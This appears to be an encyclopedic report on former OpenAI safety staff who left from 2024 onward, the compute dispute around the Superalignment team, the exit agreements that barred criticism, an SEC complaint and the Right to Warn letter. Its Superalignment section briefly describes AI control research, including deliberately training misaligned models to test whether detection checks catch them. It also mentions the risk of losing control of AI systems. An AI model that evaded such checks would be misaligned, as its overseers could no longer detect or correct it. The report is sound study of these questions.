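# Public advocacy and whistleblowing by former OpenAI safety researchers since 2024

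## Who left OpenAI's safety teams and why they spoke out

Since 2024, several people who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, have left. They have criticised the company in public or pressed for laws that would let others do so without losing their jobs or savings. They signed an open letter, testified to the US Senate, tried to file a brief in a lawsuit and wrote to state attorneys general. The dispute was still going on in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers.

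OpenAI's stated mission is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, in a way that benefits everyone. Its safety work covered several different jobs. Some staff worked on existing products, for instance to keep a chatbot from writing malware. Others worked on what *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) calls AGI safety, which concerns how to keep a future, much more capable system from causing a catastrophe. That work includes alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, and governance, the rules that companies and governments should follow.

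### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they gave themselves four years to solve the problem.

They started from the view that the existing method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would stop working. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they can't reliably do for a system far more capable than they are.

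Leike and Sutskever proposed building an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then running it at enormous scale. To make the first such system trustworthy, the team would have to train it on tasks that people struggle to grade, partly by having other AI systems help grade them. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

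The plan needed computing power ("compute"), and OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said nobody ever explained whether this meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have supplied almost nothing by the spring of 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule. The company had also pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and it wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. So the 20% figure alone can't prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

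Better evidence comes from about six people who told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips, even though its total budget never came near 20%. They said managers also routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budget rounds. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not comment to Kahn.

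### The resignations of May 2024

Both leaders left in the same week in May 2024. Sutskever had been on the OpenAI board that fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never returned to work or had any role in directing the team after that. The sources thought the team had lost the only person with enough standing inside the company to win arguments about compute. When Sutskever announced his departure, he criticised nobody and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial.

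Leike was blunter, though on 15 May he posted only that he had resigned, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later he gave his reasons in a thread on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that, over the years, safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

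OpenAI confirmed that day that the Superalignment team no longer existed as a separate unit. It told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other teams. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company says it was integrating the work more deeply into its research and had begun doing so "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI was already moving the team's work into other groups before the team's leaders resigned.

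Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer post, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, claimed that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and argued for rigorous testing of models under development. Kahn read this as a turn away from theoretical work on controlling future systems. A reasonable person could side with Altman and Brockman in this disagreement about method, but their argument doesn't answer Leike's whole complaint, because security and monitoring aren't theoretical work.

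Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account of a compute shortage and said that it got worse after the board crisis. Another said that the shortage had been there from the beginning, which would make it harder to blame on Sutskever's fall. All of them spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity, so outsiders can't tell how independent their accounts are of Leike's or of one another's.

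### Why others left

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024, told Goldman that, by his count, about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. He described people "individually giving up", not a coordinated walkout. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

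He began losing trust before the board crisis, which removed the directors most focused on AGI safety and, he said, "sealed the deal". He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, as the communications and lobbying departments gained influence over what could be published. Miles Brundage, who led a team on policies for preparing the company and society for AGI, made a similar complaint. When he left in October 2024, after more than six years, he wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). Brundage wasn't on the Superalignment team and his complaint wasn't about chips, so the two accounts are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

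Rosie Campbell, of the AGI Readiness team, left at the end of 2024, when OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. She could have looked for another job inside the company but saw none that would let her continue the work. In May 2026 she told a jury that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The same article also puts the Superalignment team's closure at the end of 2024. That date is almost certainly a mistake by the witness or the reporter, because OpenAI confirmed the closure in May 2024.

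Ordinary office politics could explain some of this criticism, but it fits some of the critics poorly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which executives lose interest in a safety team and gradually cut its funding, some of its idealists speak out, and the company then disperses the team and says its work is now everyone's job. Meta had been through this with Frances Haugen, the employee who became a whistleblower, and Google with its AI ethics team after it fired the researcher Timnit Gebru. People who have just lost a budget fight have a reason to think badly of the winners. But Kokotajlo wasn't on the team that lost its compute, and he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement although this put his equity at risk.

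Goldman cites the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who thought in 2024 that the safety community exaggerated the threat to humanity and that AGI was decades away. If they were right, OpenAI did little harm by choosing products over long-term safety research, but the choice was still at odds with what the company had announced in July 2023.

### The people who acted in public

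Most safety staff who left said little, and those who spoke out mostly did so together. On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among them Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, published the Right to Warn letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In April 2025 twelve former staff, named in Fortune (2025), asked a federal court to accept their brief in OpenAI cofounder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Less than two weeks later some of them also signed *Not for Private Gain* (2025), a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose OpenAI's plan to restructure.

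| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left | Public step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Thread on X giving his reasons |
| William Saunders | Superalignment team | February 2024 | Right to Warn letter; letter on California's AI safety bill SB 1047; Senate testimony; court brief |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment team | By May 2024 (dismissed) | Gave his own account of the dismissal |
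| Jeffrey Wu, Todor Markov | AGI safety research | By August 2024 | Court brief |
| Ryan Lowe | Safety research | By May 2024 | Letter to the attorneys general |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April 2024 | Right to Warn letter; letter on SB 1047; court brief; letter to the attorneys general |
| Miles Brundage | Led a team on AGI policy | October 2024 | Essay on his reasons for leaving |
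| Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness team | End of 2024 | Court brief; testimony in Musk's lawsuit |
| Jacob Hilton | Team not given | Before June 2024 | Right to Warn letter; court brief; letter to the attorneys general |
| Carroll Wainwright | Team not given | Before June 2024 | Right to Warn letter; court brief |
| Daniel Ziegler | Team not given | Before June 2024 | Right to Warn letter |
| Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry | Team not given | Before April 2025 | Court brief; letter to the attorneys general |

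The press has tended to call everyone in this group a safety researcher, but the label is only loosely accurate. Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner worked on alignment itself, while Kokotajlo, Brundage and Campbell worked on how a company or a society should prepare for AGI. Campbell's team worried in particular about a few companies gaining control of most of the world's AI capability. Goldman counts Wu and Markov among the departed AGI safety researchers without naming their teams.

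There is less evidence about the others. The Right to Warn letter lists Hilton, Wainwright and Ziegler only as "formerly OpenAI", and the dates in their rows show only that they had left by the time they signed. Adler, Krueger and Sastry were among the twelve people behind the court brief. Fortune reported that most of the twelve had titles related to AI safety and alignment research and policy, but did not specify who held which title.

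### What the law lets a former employee say

Vested equity is a share in the company's value that an employee has already earned by working there. It can be worth millions of dollars, as Windows Central noted in *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices*, and former staff often still hold it years after leaving. That gives them reason to keep quiet and to want the company to prosper. Markov, who was supporting Musk's side, told Fortune that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

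A confidentiality agreement forbids a departing researcher to disclose non-public information. If she leaves because she believes the company gave her team too little compute, she can't publish the internal allocation figures, but she can still say that she thinks the company neglects safety. A non-disparagement clause would forbid that criticism too, even if it were true and based only on what newspapers had already printed.

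Trade secret law limits what a former researcher can disclose even if she never signed an agreement. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep private, such as the inner parameters of an unreleased model. The Right to Warn letter asked for freedom to raise concerns only so long as companies' trade secrets stayed protected.

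Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to retaliate, for example by dismissal or loss of pay, against people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients. The Right to Warn letter called ordinary protections insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated.

In 2024, no federal statute required AI developers to run the safety tests they had publicly promised. An engineer who discovered that her company had released a powerful model without running them would have had no violation to report, however dangerous the model, and the company could probably have dismissed her for going to a journalist or a senator. But if the company had also told its investors that it had run the tests, that might have been securities fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 would have protected her from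 retaliation for reporting it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

California's rules on exit agreements are similarly limited. They stop employers from using these agreements to silence people about conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. They don't cover a general complaint that a company is pursuing reckless research, unless the speaker has reason to believe the research breaks the law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 is broader, covering reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without requiring proof that anyone broke a law. But it protects federal employees, not those of private companies such as OpenAI.

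## The exit agreements that barred criticism, and their withdrawal

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and told them that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. The exit agreement containing this promise also included a release of legal claims and strict confidentiality terms. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) first described the agreement publicly in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, and gave it as the reason so many people had left the company without explaining why.

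### How the agreement worked

OpenAI was a private company, so its staff couldn't sell their equity on a stock exchange. Until the company restructured in October 2025, they held profit participation units rather than ordinary shares. The National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) describes these units as profit-linked awards with a limit on the payout. Employees earned them gradually under a vesting schedule. To turn them into cash, they generally had to wait for a tender offer, in which a private company lets staff sell some of their holdings.

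People in Silicon Valley usually regard vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already been paid. But OpenAI's offer letter mentioned a "general release" that employees would have to sign when they left. Under the founding documents of the holding company that handled employees' equity units, those who didn't sign within 60 days would lose their vested units. Piper published these documents in Vox on 22 May 2024, five days after her first article.

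A general release is normally a promise not to sue, and companies often ask for one in return for severance pay. A new employee who read those words would have had little reason to expect anything more. When she left, OpenAI sent her a separation letter that repeated the 60-day condition, and an agreement that contained both the release and a lifetime non-disparagement clause.

The agreement was also secret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), an online post, quotes a passage in which the employee promises to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". Piper wrote that a former employee would break the agreement just by acknowledging it existed. Someone who had signed it therefore couldn't tell a journalist that she wasn't allowed to talk, or warn a colleague who was about to resign. When William Saunders left the Superalignment team in February 2024 and somebody asked him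 why, he answered "no comment", and outsiders couldn't tell whether he had nothing to add or had signed such an agreement.

Researchers who signed could still lose money, because OpenAI could also take their units if they later broke the agreement. A researcher who had signed in 2022 and still held units in 2024 had as much reason to keep quiet as one who was just leaving.

People disagreed about how much else the agreement barred. The *Canaries* post first described a "non-interference" provision as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who later signed the Right to Warn letter, argued that it was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships. The post was updated to include his objection, with a note that its writers weren't lawyers and weren't confident he was wrong. His reading seems more natural, since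 the agreement's passage on liability also lists duties not to compete and not to poach, but a departing employee without a lawyer would have had to guess what the provision covered.

A departing employee might not have had time to find a lawyer. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, even though the separation letter allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative said that refusing to sign "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that the company was "just doing things by the book". According to Piper, most people gave in.

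One man refused the first agreement he received and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he wouldn't be eligible for future tender offers if he didn't sign.

This second threat could cost a person nearly as much as the first. Suppose a former employee holds units worth $1 million at the latest sale price. If OpenAI cancels them, she has nothing. If it lets her keep them but excludes her from every sale, she can't spend any of that money. OpenAI could do this and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. When Piper asked whether the company had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. Someone at OpenAI had told a former employee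 the opposite, and the spokesperson's answer didn't explain why.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement when he quit in April 2024. He wrote online that his equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Time magazine later valued the equity at about $2 million.

If both figures are right, the family had about $2.35 million with the units and about $350,000 without them, so the units were worth between five and six times as much as everything else the family owned. This may be why Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* reported that one former employee had given up equity equal to several times his family's net worth. The calculation is rough because the units had no public price and the two figures may be based on different valuations.

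By giving up this money, he kept only the right to give his opinion of OpenAI and to talk about the exit agreement itself. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He said at the time that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in the future, but that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it.

This was useful almost at once, because Piper could name him as someone who had given up his equity rather than sign. Anyone who had signed would have broken the agreement by confirming that it existed.

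On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. By that account, Kokotajlo never lost his. Engadget wrote the next day that it was unclear whether the employee who had refused to sign would get his equity back. But OpenAI's promise covered people in his position, so he would have kept his units if the company honored it.

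His statement that he had given up the equity doesn't conflict with this. When he made the decision that would forfeit the units, he didn't know that OpenAI would change its policy. He left in April, so the 60 days hadn't run out when the company made its promise in May.

### Altman's apology and the leaked documents

Piper's first article appeared on Friday 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike gave his reasons for resigning. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. Her sources said this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was a change, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

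Altman posted an apology the next day. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", but said that OpenAI had never used it and that it should never have been in any document. He said he hadn't known about it and should have. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told employees in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had taken to notice.

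On 22 May Piper published her second article with the documents, several of which carried the signatures of the people who had apologised.

| Document | What it contained | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Founding documents of the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Loss of vested units without a general release within 60 days; power to reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero; power to decide who may sell in a tender offer | Sam Altman |
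| Separation letter | Requirement to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | Lifelong non-disparagement clause and secrecy, in return for units the employee had already earned | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

This evidence doesn't contradict Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. The documents show that the company had the power to cancel units and threatened to use it, but Piper didn't report a case in which it did.

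His claim that he didn't know is weaker. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that he did know, which goes a little too far. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and a signature doesn't prove the signer read every clause. But it does make him responsible for the text, and all three signatures on the page Piper found were his. OpenAI didn't answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted the documents.

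It's much harder to believe that the company as a whole didn't know. Kwon had signed a letter that stated the condition plainly. The representatives who emailed departing employees that spring also knew about it and described it as routine. Kwon said his team had noticed the provision about a month before the scandal, but the company announced no change until after Vox published its article. He said the company had been working to fix it as quickly as possible, but even if that's true, the article clearly sped up the change.

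### Who was free to speak afterwards

OpenAI announced on 22 May that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It contacted former staff the following day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covers "a majority" of past employees.

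A clause is mutual if the company has also promised not to criticise the employee. Treating these clauses differently makes some sense, because the employee may value the company's silence and may not want OpenAI to end the arrangement unilaterally. But people usually get such a promise by negotiating for it, and senior people, who tend to know the most, are best able to negotiate. OpenAI didn't publish a list of those who still had mutual clauses, so when a former executive says nothing about the company, outsiders still can't be sure that he is free to speak.

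The release was also narrower than it sounded. It ended the duty not to disparage, but OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the other duties in the exit agreement, such as the promises not to poach staff and to keep the terms secret. Secrecy would have been hard to enforce, though, because Vox had published the papers. Former employees were also still bound by trade secret law and the confidentiality agreements they had signed on joining.

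The release also did not address OpenAI's power to exclude people from tender offers. Piper called the announcement a huge step forward from Altman's first apology, but wrote that OpenAI should also promise not to exclude anyone from these sales for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

Some online observers doubted that OpenAI would keep its word, suspecting, for example, that it might privately ask former staff to sign a new agreement in exchange for release from the old one. Others thought the announcement alone had settled the matter. They were probably right about the law, because a company that has publicly released people from a promise would have great trouble suing them for breaking it. On 4 June, twelve days after the message to former staff, current and former employees published the Right to Warn letter, which asked all advanced AI companies to give up clauses that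 barred criticism over risks.

### Would a court have enforced the clauses?

OpenAI withdrew the clauses before any court ruled on them, so it isn't certain whether they were legal. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", but that doesn't necessarily mean it was illegal.

The most basic objection to the exit agreements comes from contract law, under which a promise normally binds a person only if she gets something in return, called consideration. OpenAI offered departing employees their own vested equity in return for silence. If an employee already owned that equity, OpenAI was giving her nothing, and the promise didn't bind her.

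OpenAI could have replied that the units didn't fully belong to her. Her right to keep them had always depended on her signing a general release, so by letting her keep them the company gave her something she would otherwise have lost. This argument has some support in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, in January 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a partnership to withhold money from former partners who had joined competitors, because they had accepted that condition in the partnership agreement.

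But those partners had agreed in advance to the condition that the partnership enforced, while OpenAI's employees had agreed in advance to a general release. The company's reply works only if the term "general release" can cover a lifelong ban on criticism, and in its ordinary meaning it can't. A court could well have decided that OpenAI was entitled to a promise not to sue and nothing more.

OpenAI had a stronger legal position on tender offers. The holding company's documents gave it complete discretion over who could sell, so it would have been hard for an employee to claim she had lost a right to sell. She could have argued that the company was using its discretion in bad faith, to punish her for something it had no right to forbid, but that case would have been harder to win than one over cancelled equity.

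California law gave employees some further arguments. Employers there can't make workers sign a release to receive wages they have already earned, though it's unclear whether units in a holding company count as wages. Employers must also give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. Seven calendar days normally include exactly five business days, so the OpenAI representative may have meant this rule by "the book". If so, the company was giving people the legal minimum to decide about what could be millions of dollars.

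Federal labour law was also relevant. The National Labor Relations Act protects the right of most private-sector employees to act together over pay and working conditions. In February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, decided *McLaren Macomb*, 372 NLRB No. 58. A Michigan hospital had offered severance agreements to eleven workers it had laid off. In return for the money, the workers had to promise not to disparage the hospital or disclose the agreement's terms. The board ruled that the hospital broke the law by offering such an agreement, whether or not anybody signed it, because the offer pressed workers to give up their rights under the Act.

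OpenAI's agreement looks worse than the hospital's because the hospital offered its workers extra money, while OpenAI threatened to take away what its staff had already earned. Both agreements banned criticism in terms broad enough to cover complaints about pay and management.

The ruling would still have helped only some of the former staff. The Act doesn't protect supervisors, which probably rules out people who led teams, such as Leike and Miles Brundage. Employees must normally file a charge within six months, so many who had left in earlier years were too late. The board's authority on this has also weakened. In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital but declined to endorse the board's broader reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew a memo that had told its staff to apply the ruling widely.

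Whether the Act protects a researcher's criticism may also depend on its subject. A researcher who says that managers denied her team the chips it needed is arguably talking about working conditions, but one who says that the company's next model could cause a catastrophe is talking about danger to the public, which the Act isn't meant to address. The board could have struck down the whole clause as too broad, which would have helped the second researcher. But a clause rewritten to allow complaints about working conditions and forbid everything else might have passed.

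These arguments were of limited use to someone with seven days to decide. A clause that a court would throw out can still silence people who don't want to spend years in litigation. After Piper's first article, some people online suggested that lawyers write a public memo showing that the agreements were unenforceable, so that former staff would feel free to speak. Others replied that people with millions of dollars in equity could hire their own lawyers. Both sides were probably right about some former staff, though someone who wants a quiet life may not hire a lawyer even if she can afford one.

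Companies can also decide that such clauses are worth the legal risk. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over the company's confidentiality rules, said in The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) that employers have learned that leaks sometimes cost them far more than lawsuits do.

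### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent SEC chair Gary Gensler a seven-page letter asking for a prompt investigation. A legally protected whistleblower gave a copy to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Post obtained the letter from Grassley's office and reported on it on 13 July.

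The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule prohibits impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarizes the rule the same way. Impeding includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against that person.

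The SEC can enforce its rule against impeding whistleblowers without showing that a company stopped anyone from reporting. In 2015 it penalised the engineering contractor KBR, whose confidentiality statements required employees to get the legal department's approval before discussing internal investigations with outsiders. The agency said it didn't know of any employee whom the statements had kept from reporting. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, because its separation agreements made departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards.

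Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
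- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the money that Congress had set aside to reward whistleblowers.

The last of these matters because the SEC pays large rewards. When a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who made it can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. An agreement that takes away the reward removes a financial reason to report that can outweigh an employee's fear of losing equity.

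Kohn's letter cited earlier SEC cases for each point. The case most relevant to the ban on revealing the agreement ended in an $18 million penalty against J.P. Morgan Securities in January 2024. The firm had required some clients to keep their settlements secret, including the fact that they had settled.

The letter also cited the case of KBR to answer the objection that OpenAI had already changed its paperwork. The SEC penalised KBR even though it had agreed to correct its wording and contact the employees who had signed the old version. Kohn asked the agency to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about their right to report violations.

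OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This only partly answers the complaint, because a policy that allows reporting doesn't help an employee much if she signs a contract that contradicts it and puts her equity at risk. But the agreements attached to the complaint aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether they lacked the exceptions.

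*Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) goes further and suggests that the agreements may have broken federal obstruction of justice laws. Kohn's letter to the SEC cites a statute that makes it a crime to harm someone, for example by interfering with their job, in retaliation for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. This part of the case looks weak, because a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI knowingly punished somebody for talking to the authorities, and no such person has come forward publicly.

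Nobody has publicly claimed to have filed the complaint. Kohn said only that his firm acted for "one or more employees or former employees", which does not establish whether Kokotajlo, Saunders or any other critic who spoke under their own name filed it.

Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded, but the Post couldn't establish whether it had opened an investigation. No SEC penalty or order against OpenAI over the agreements has become public since then. The agency may still have investigated, since it normally keeps investigations confidential and often closes them without an announcement.

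Even a complete victory would have had modest effects. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in May 2024, so a fine as large as J.P. Morgan's would have been about 0.02% of its value. And Rule 21F-17 protects only people who talk to the SEC about securities law.

### Questions from Congress

On 22 July 2024, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) contains twelve questions about safety, security and employment, two of which concern the exit agreements. The senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI wouldn't enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other provision that the company could use to penalise employees who raised concerns in public, such as the power to keep them out of tender offers.

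Kwon replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that, in answer to the first question, he said OpenAI wouldn't enforce the agreements against current or former employees except where the agreements were mutual. The company had taken the same position in May.

His answer on tender offers left open whether OpenAI might exclude people from them. One critic found it puzzling that the company hadn't simply ruled this out. OpenAI had little to gain from excluding anyone, since it would look terrible after Altman had written that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". But as long as the point stayed vague, former staff had a reason to be a little afraid.

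The senators also asked about the compute pledge, and Kwon said the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years. The same critic objected to the wording because the pledge counted only compute secured by July 2023. The company was adding capacity quickly, so a reader who took the reply to mean 20% of its current compute would be badly misled. The reply also described the purpose as safety-related research, which is broader than the problem the Superalignment team worked on.

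Grassley sent Altman a separate letter on 1 August, after his staff had twice spoken with OpenAI's staff and asked for records. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought the company's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each disclosure. Any such requests would confirm that staff believed they needed OpenAI's permission, which was one of the allegations in the SEC complaint. An answer of zero would be harder to interpret, because people who thought they needed permission might have decided not to ask.

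Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. An honest answer would have shown whether the complaint had led to one.

Other members of Congress followed with a letter about Kwon's reply to the senators. According to Orrick (2024), a law firm that tracks regulation, they gave Altman until 22 August to respond on five subjects, including OpenAI's phone line for employees to raise concerns, the employee handbook, and how Kwon's reply addressed the non-disparagement provisions.

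OpenAI did not have to answer any of these letters. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but an individual member can't, and Grassley's party was then in the minority in the Senate. In May 2025, with his party in the majority, he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

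## The June 2024 letter on a right to warn

By late May 2024 most former staff were free to criticize OpenAI, but their confidentiality agreements still stopped them from publishing internal facts that might have made their criticism persuasive. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked every company building advanced AI to let staff raise concerns about risk outside the company and, in some circumstances, disclose confidential information in the process.

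### Who signed it

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two more former employees and four current ones signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic.

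Newspapers reported these numbers inconsistently. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, beSpacific's extract from that day's New York Times report, puts the number of OpenAI people in the group at nine. Verma and Tiku's Washington Post article, *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, also lists Anthropic as an employer, though its only connection with the letter was that Nanda had once worked there.

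The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, and Russell co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. Their endorsements show that some leading researchers took the risks seriously, but the field did not agree about them. According to The Decoder, LeCun accused all three of fearmongering.

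The group grew out of the dispute over exit agreements. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces it to Kokotajlo's online posts about leaving OpenAI and refusing to sign. After Vox published its first article on the dispute, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented Frances Haugen, offered to advise Kokotajlo for free, and Kokotajlo passed Lessig's name on to others. About a week after the letter came out, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he represented 15 former OpenAI employees. Seven former OpenAI employees had signed the letter, so at least eight of his clients had not signed it, even anonymously.

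The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, found it telling that none of the current OpenAI signatories gave their names, but noted that the group was a small share of everyone who had worked there. Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers. He signed partly to make clear that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI.

### The argument

The signatories listed risks that ranged from deeper inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of AI systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. Their argument for letting employees speak then had five premises:

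1. AI companies know things about their systems' abilities, safeguards and dangers that the public doesn't.
2. They have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and their own governance arrangements aren't enough to change this.
3. They have only weak duties to share the information with governments, and none to share it with the public.
4. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stop them.
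5. Whistleblower laws don't help enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many AI risks aren't yet regulated.

It was already clear in June 2024 that the companies knew more than the public. A company can test a model for months before anyone outside sees it, and it chooses which results to publish. At OpenAI, even the board may not have known enough. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Sam Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, Verma and Tiku reported. Toner had been on the losing side of the dispute over his firing, and The Decoder noted that the new board and a law firm's investigation had cleared Altman.

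The financial incentives were just as obvious. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to overrule commercial interests, but when it fired the chief executive, he was back within five days. Platformer's Casey Newton wrote that the vast majority of employees had threatened to quit, and their equity would be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI carried on as an ordinary startup. The episode is good evidence for the signatories' view that a company can't rely on an unusual corporate structure to restrain itself.

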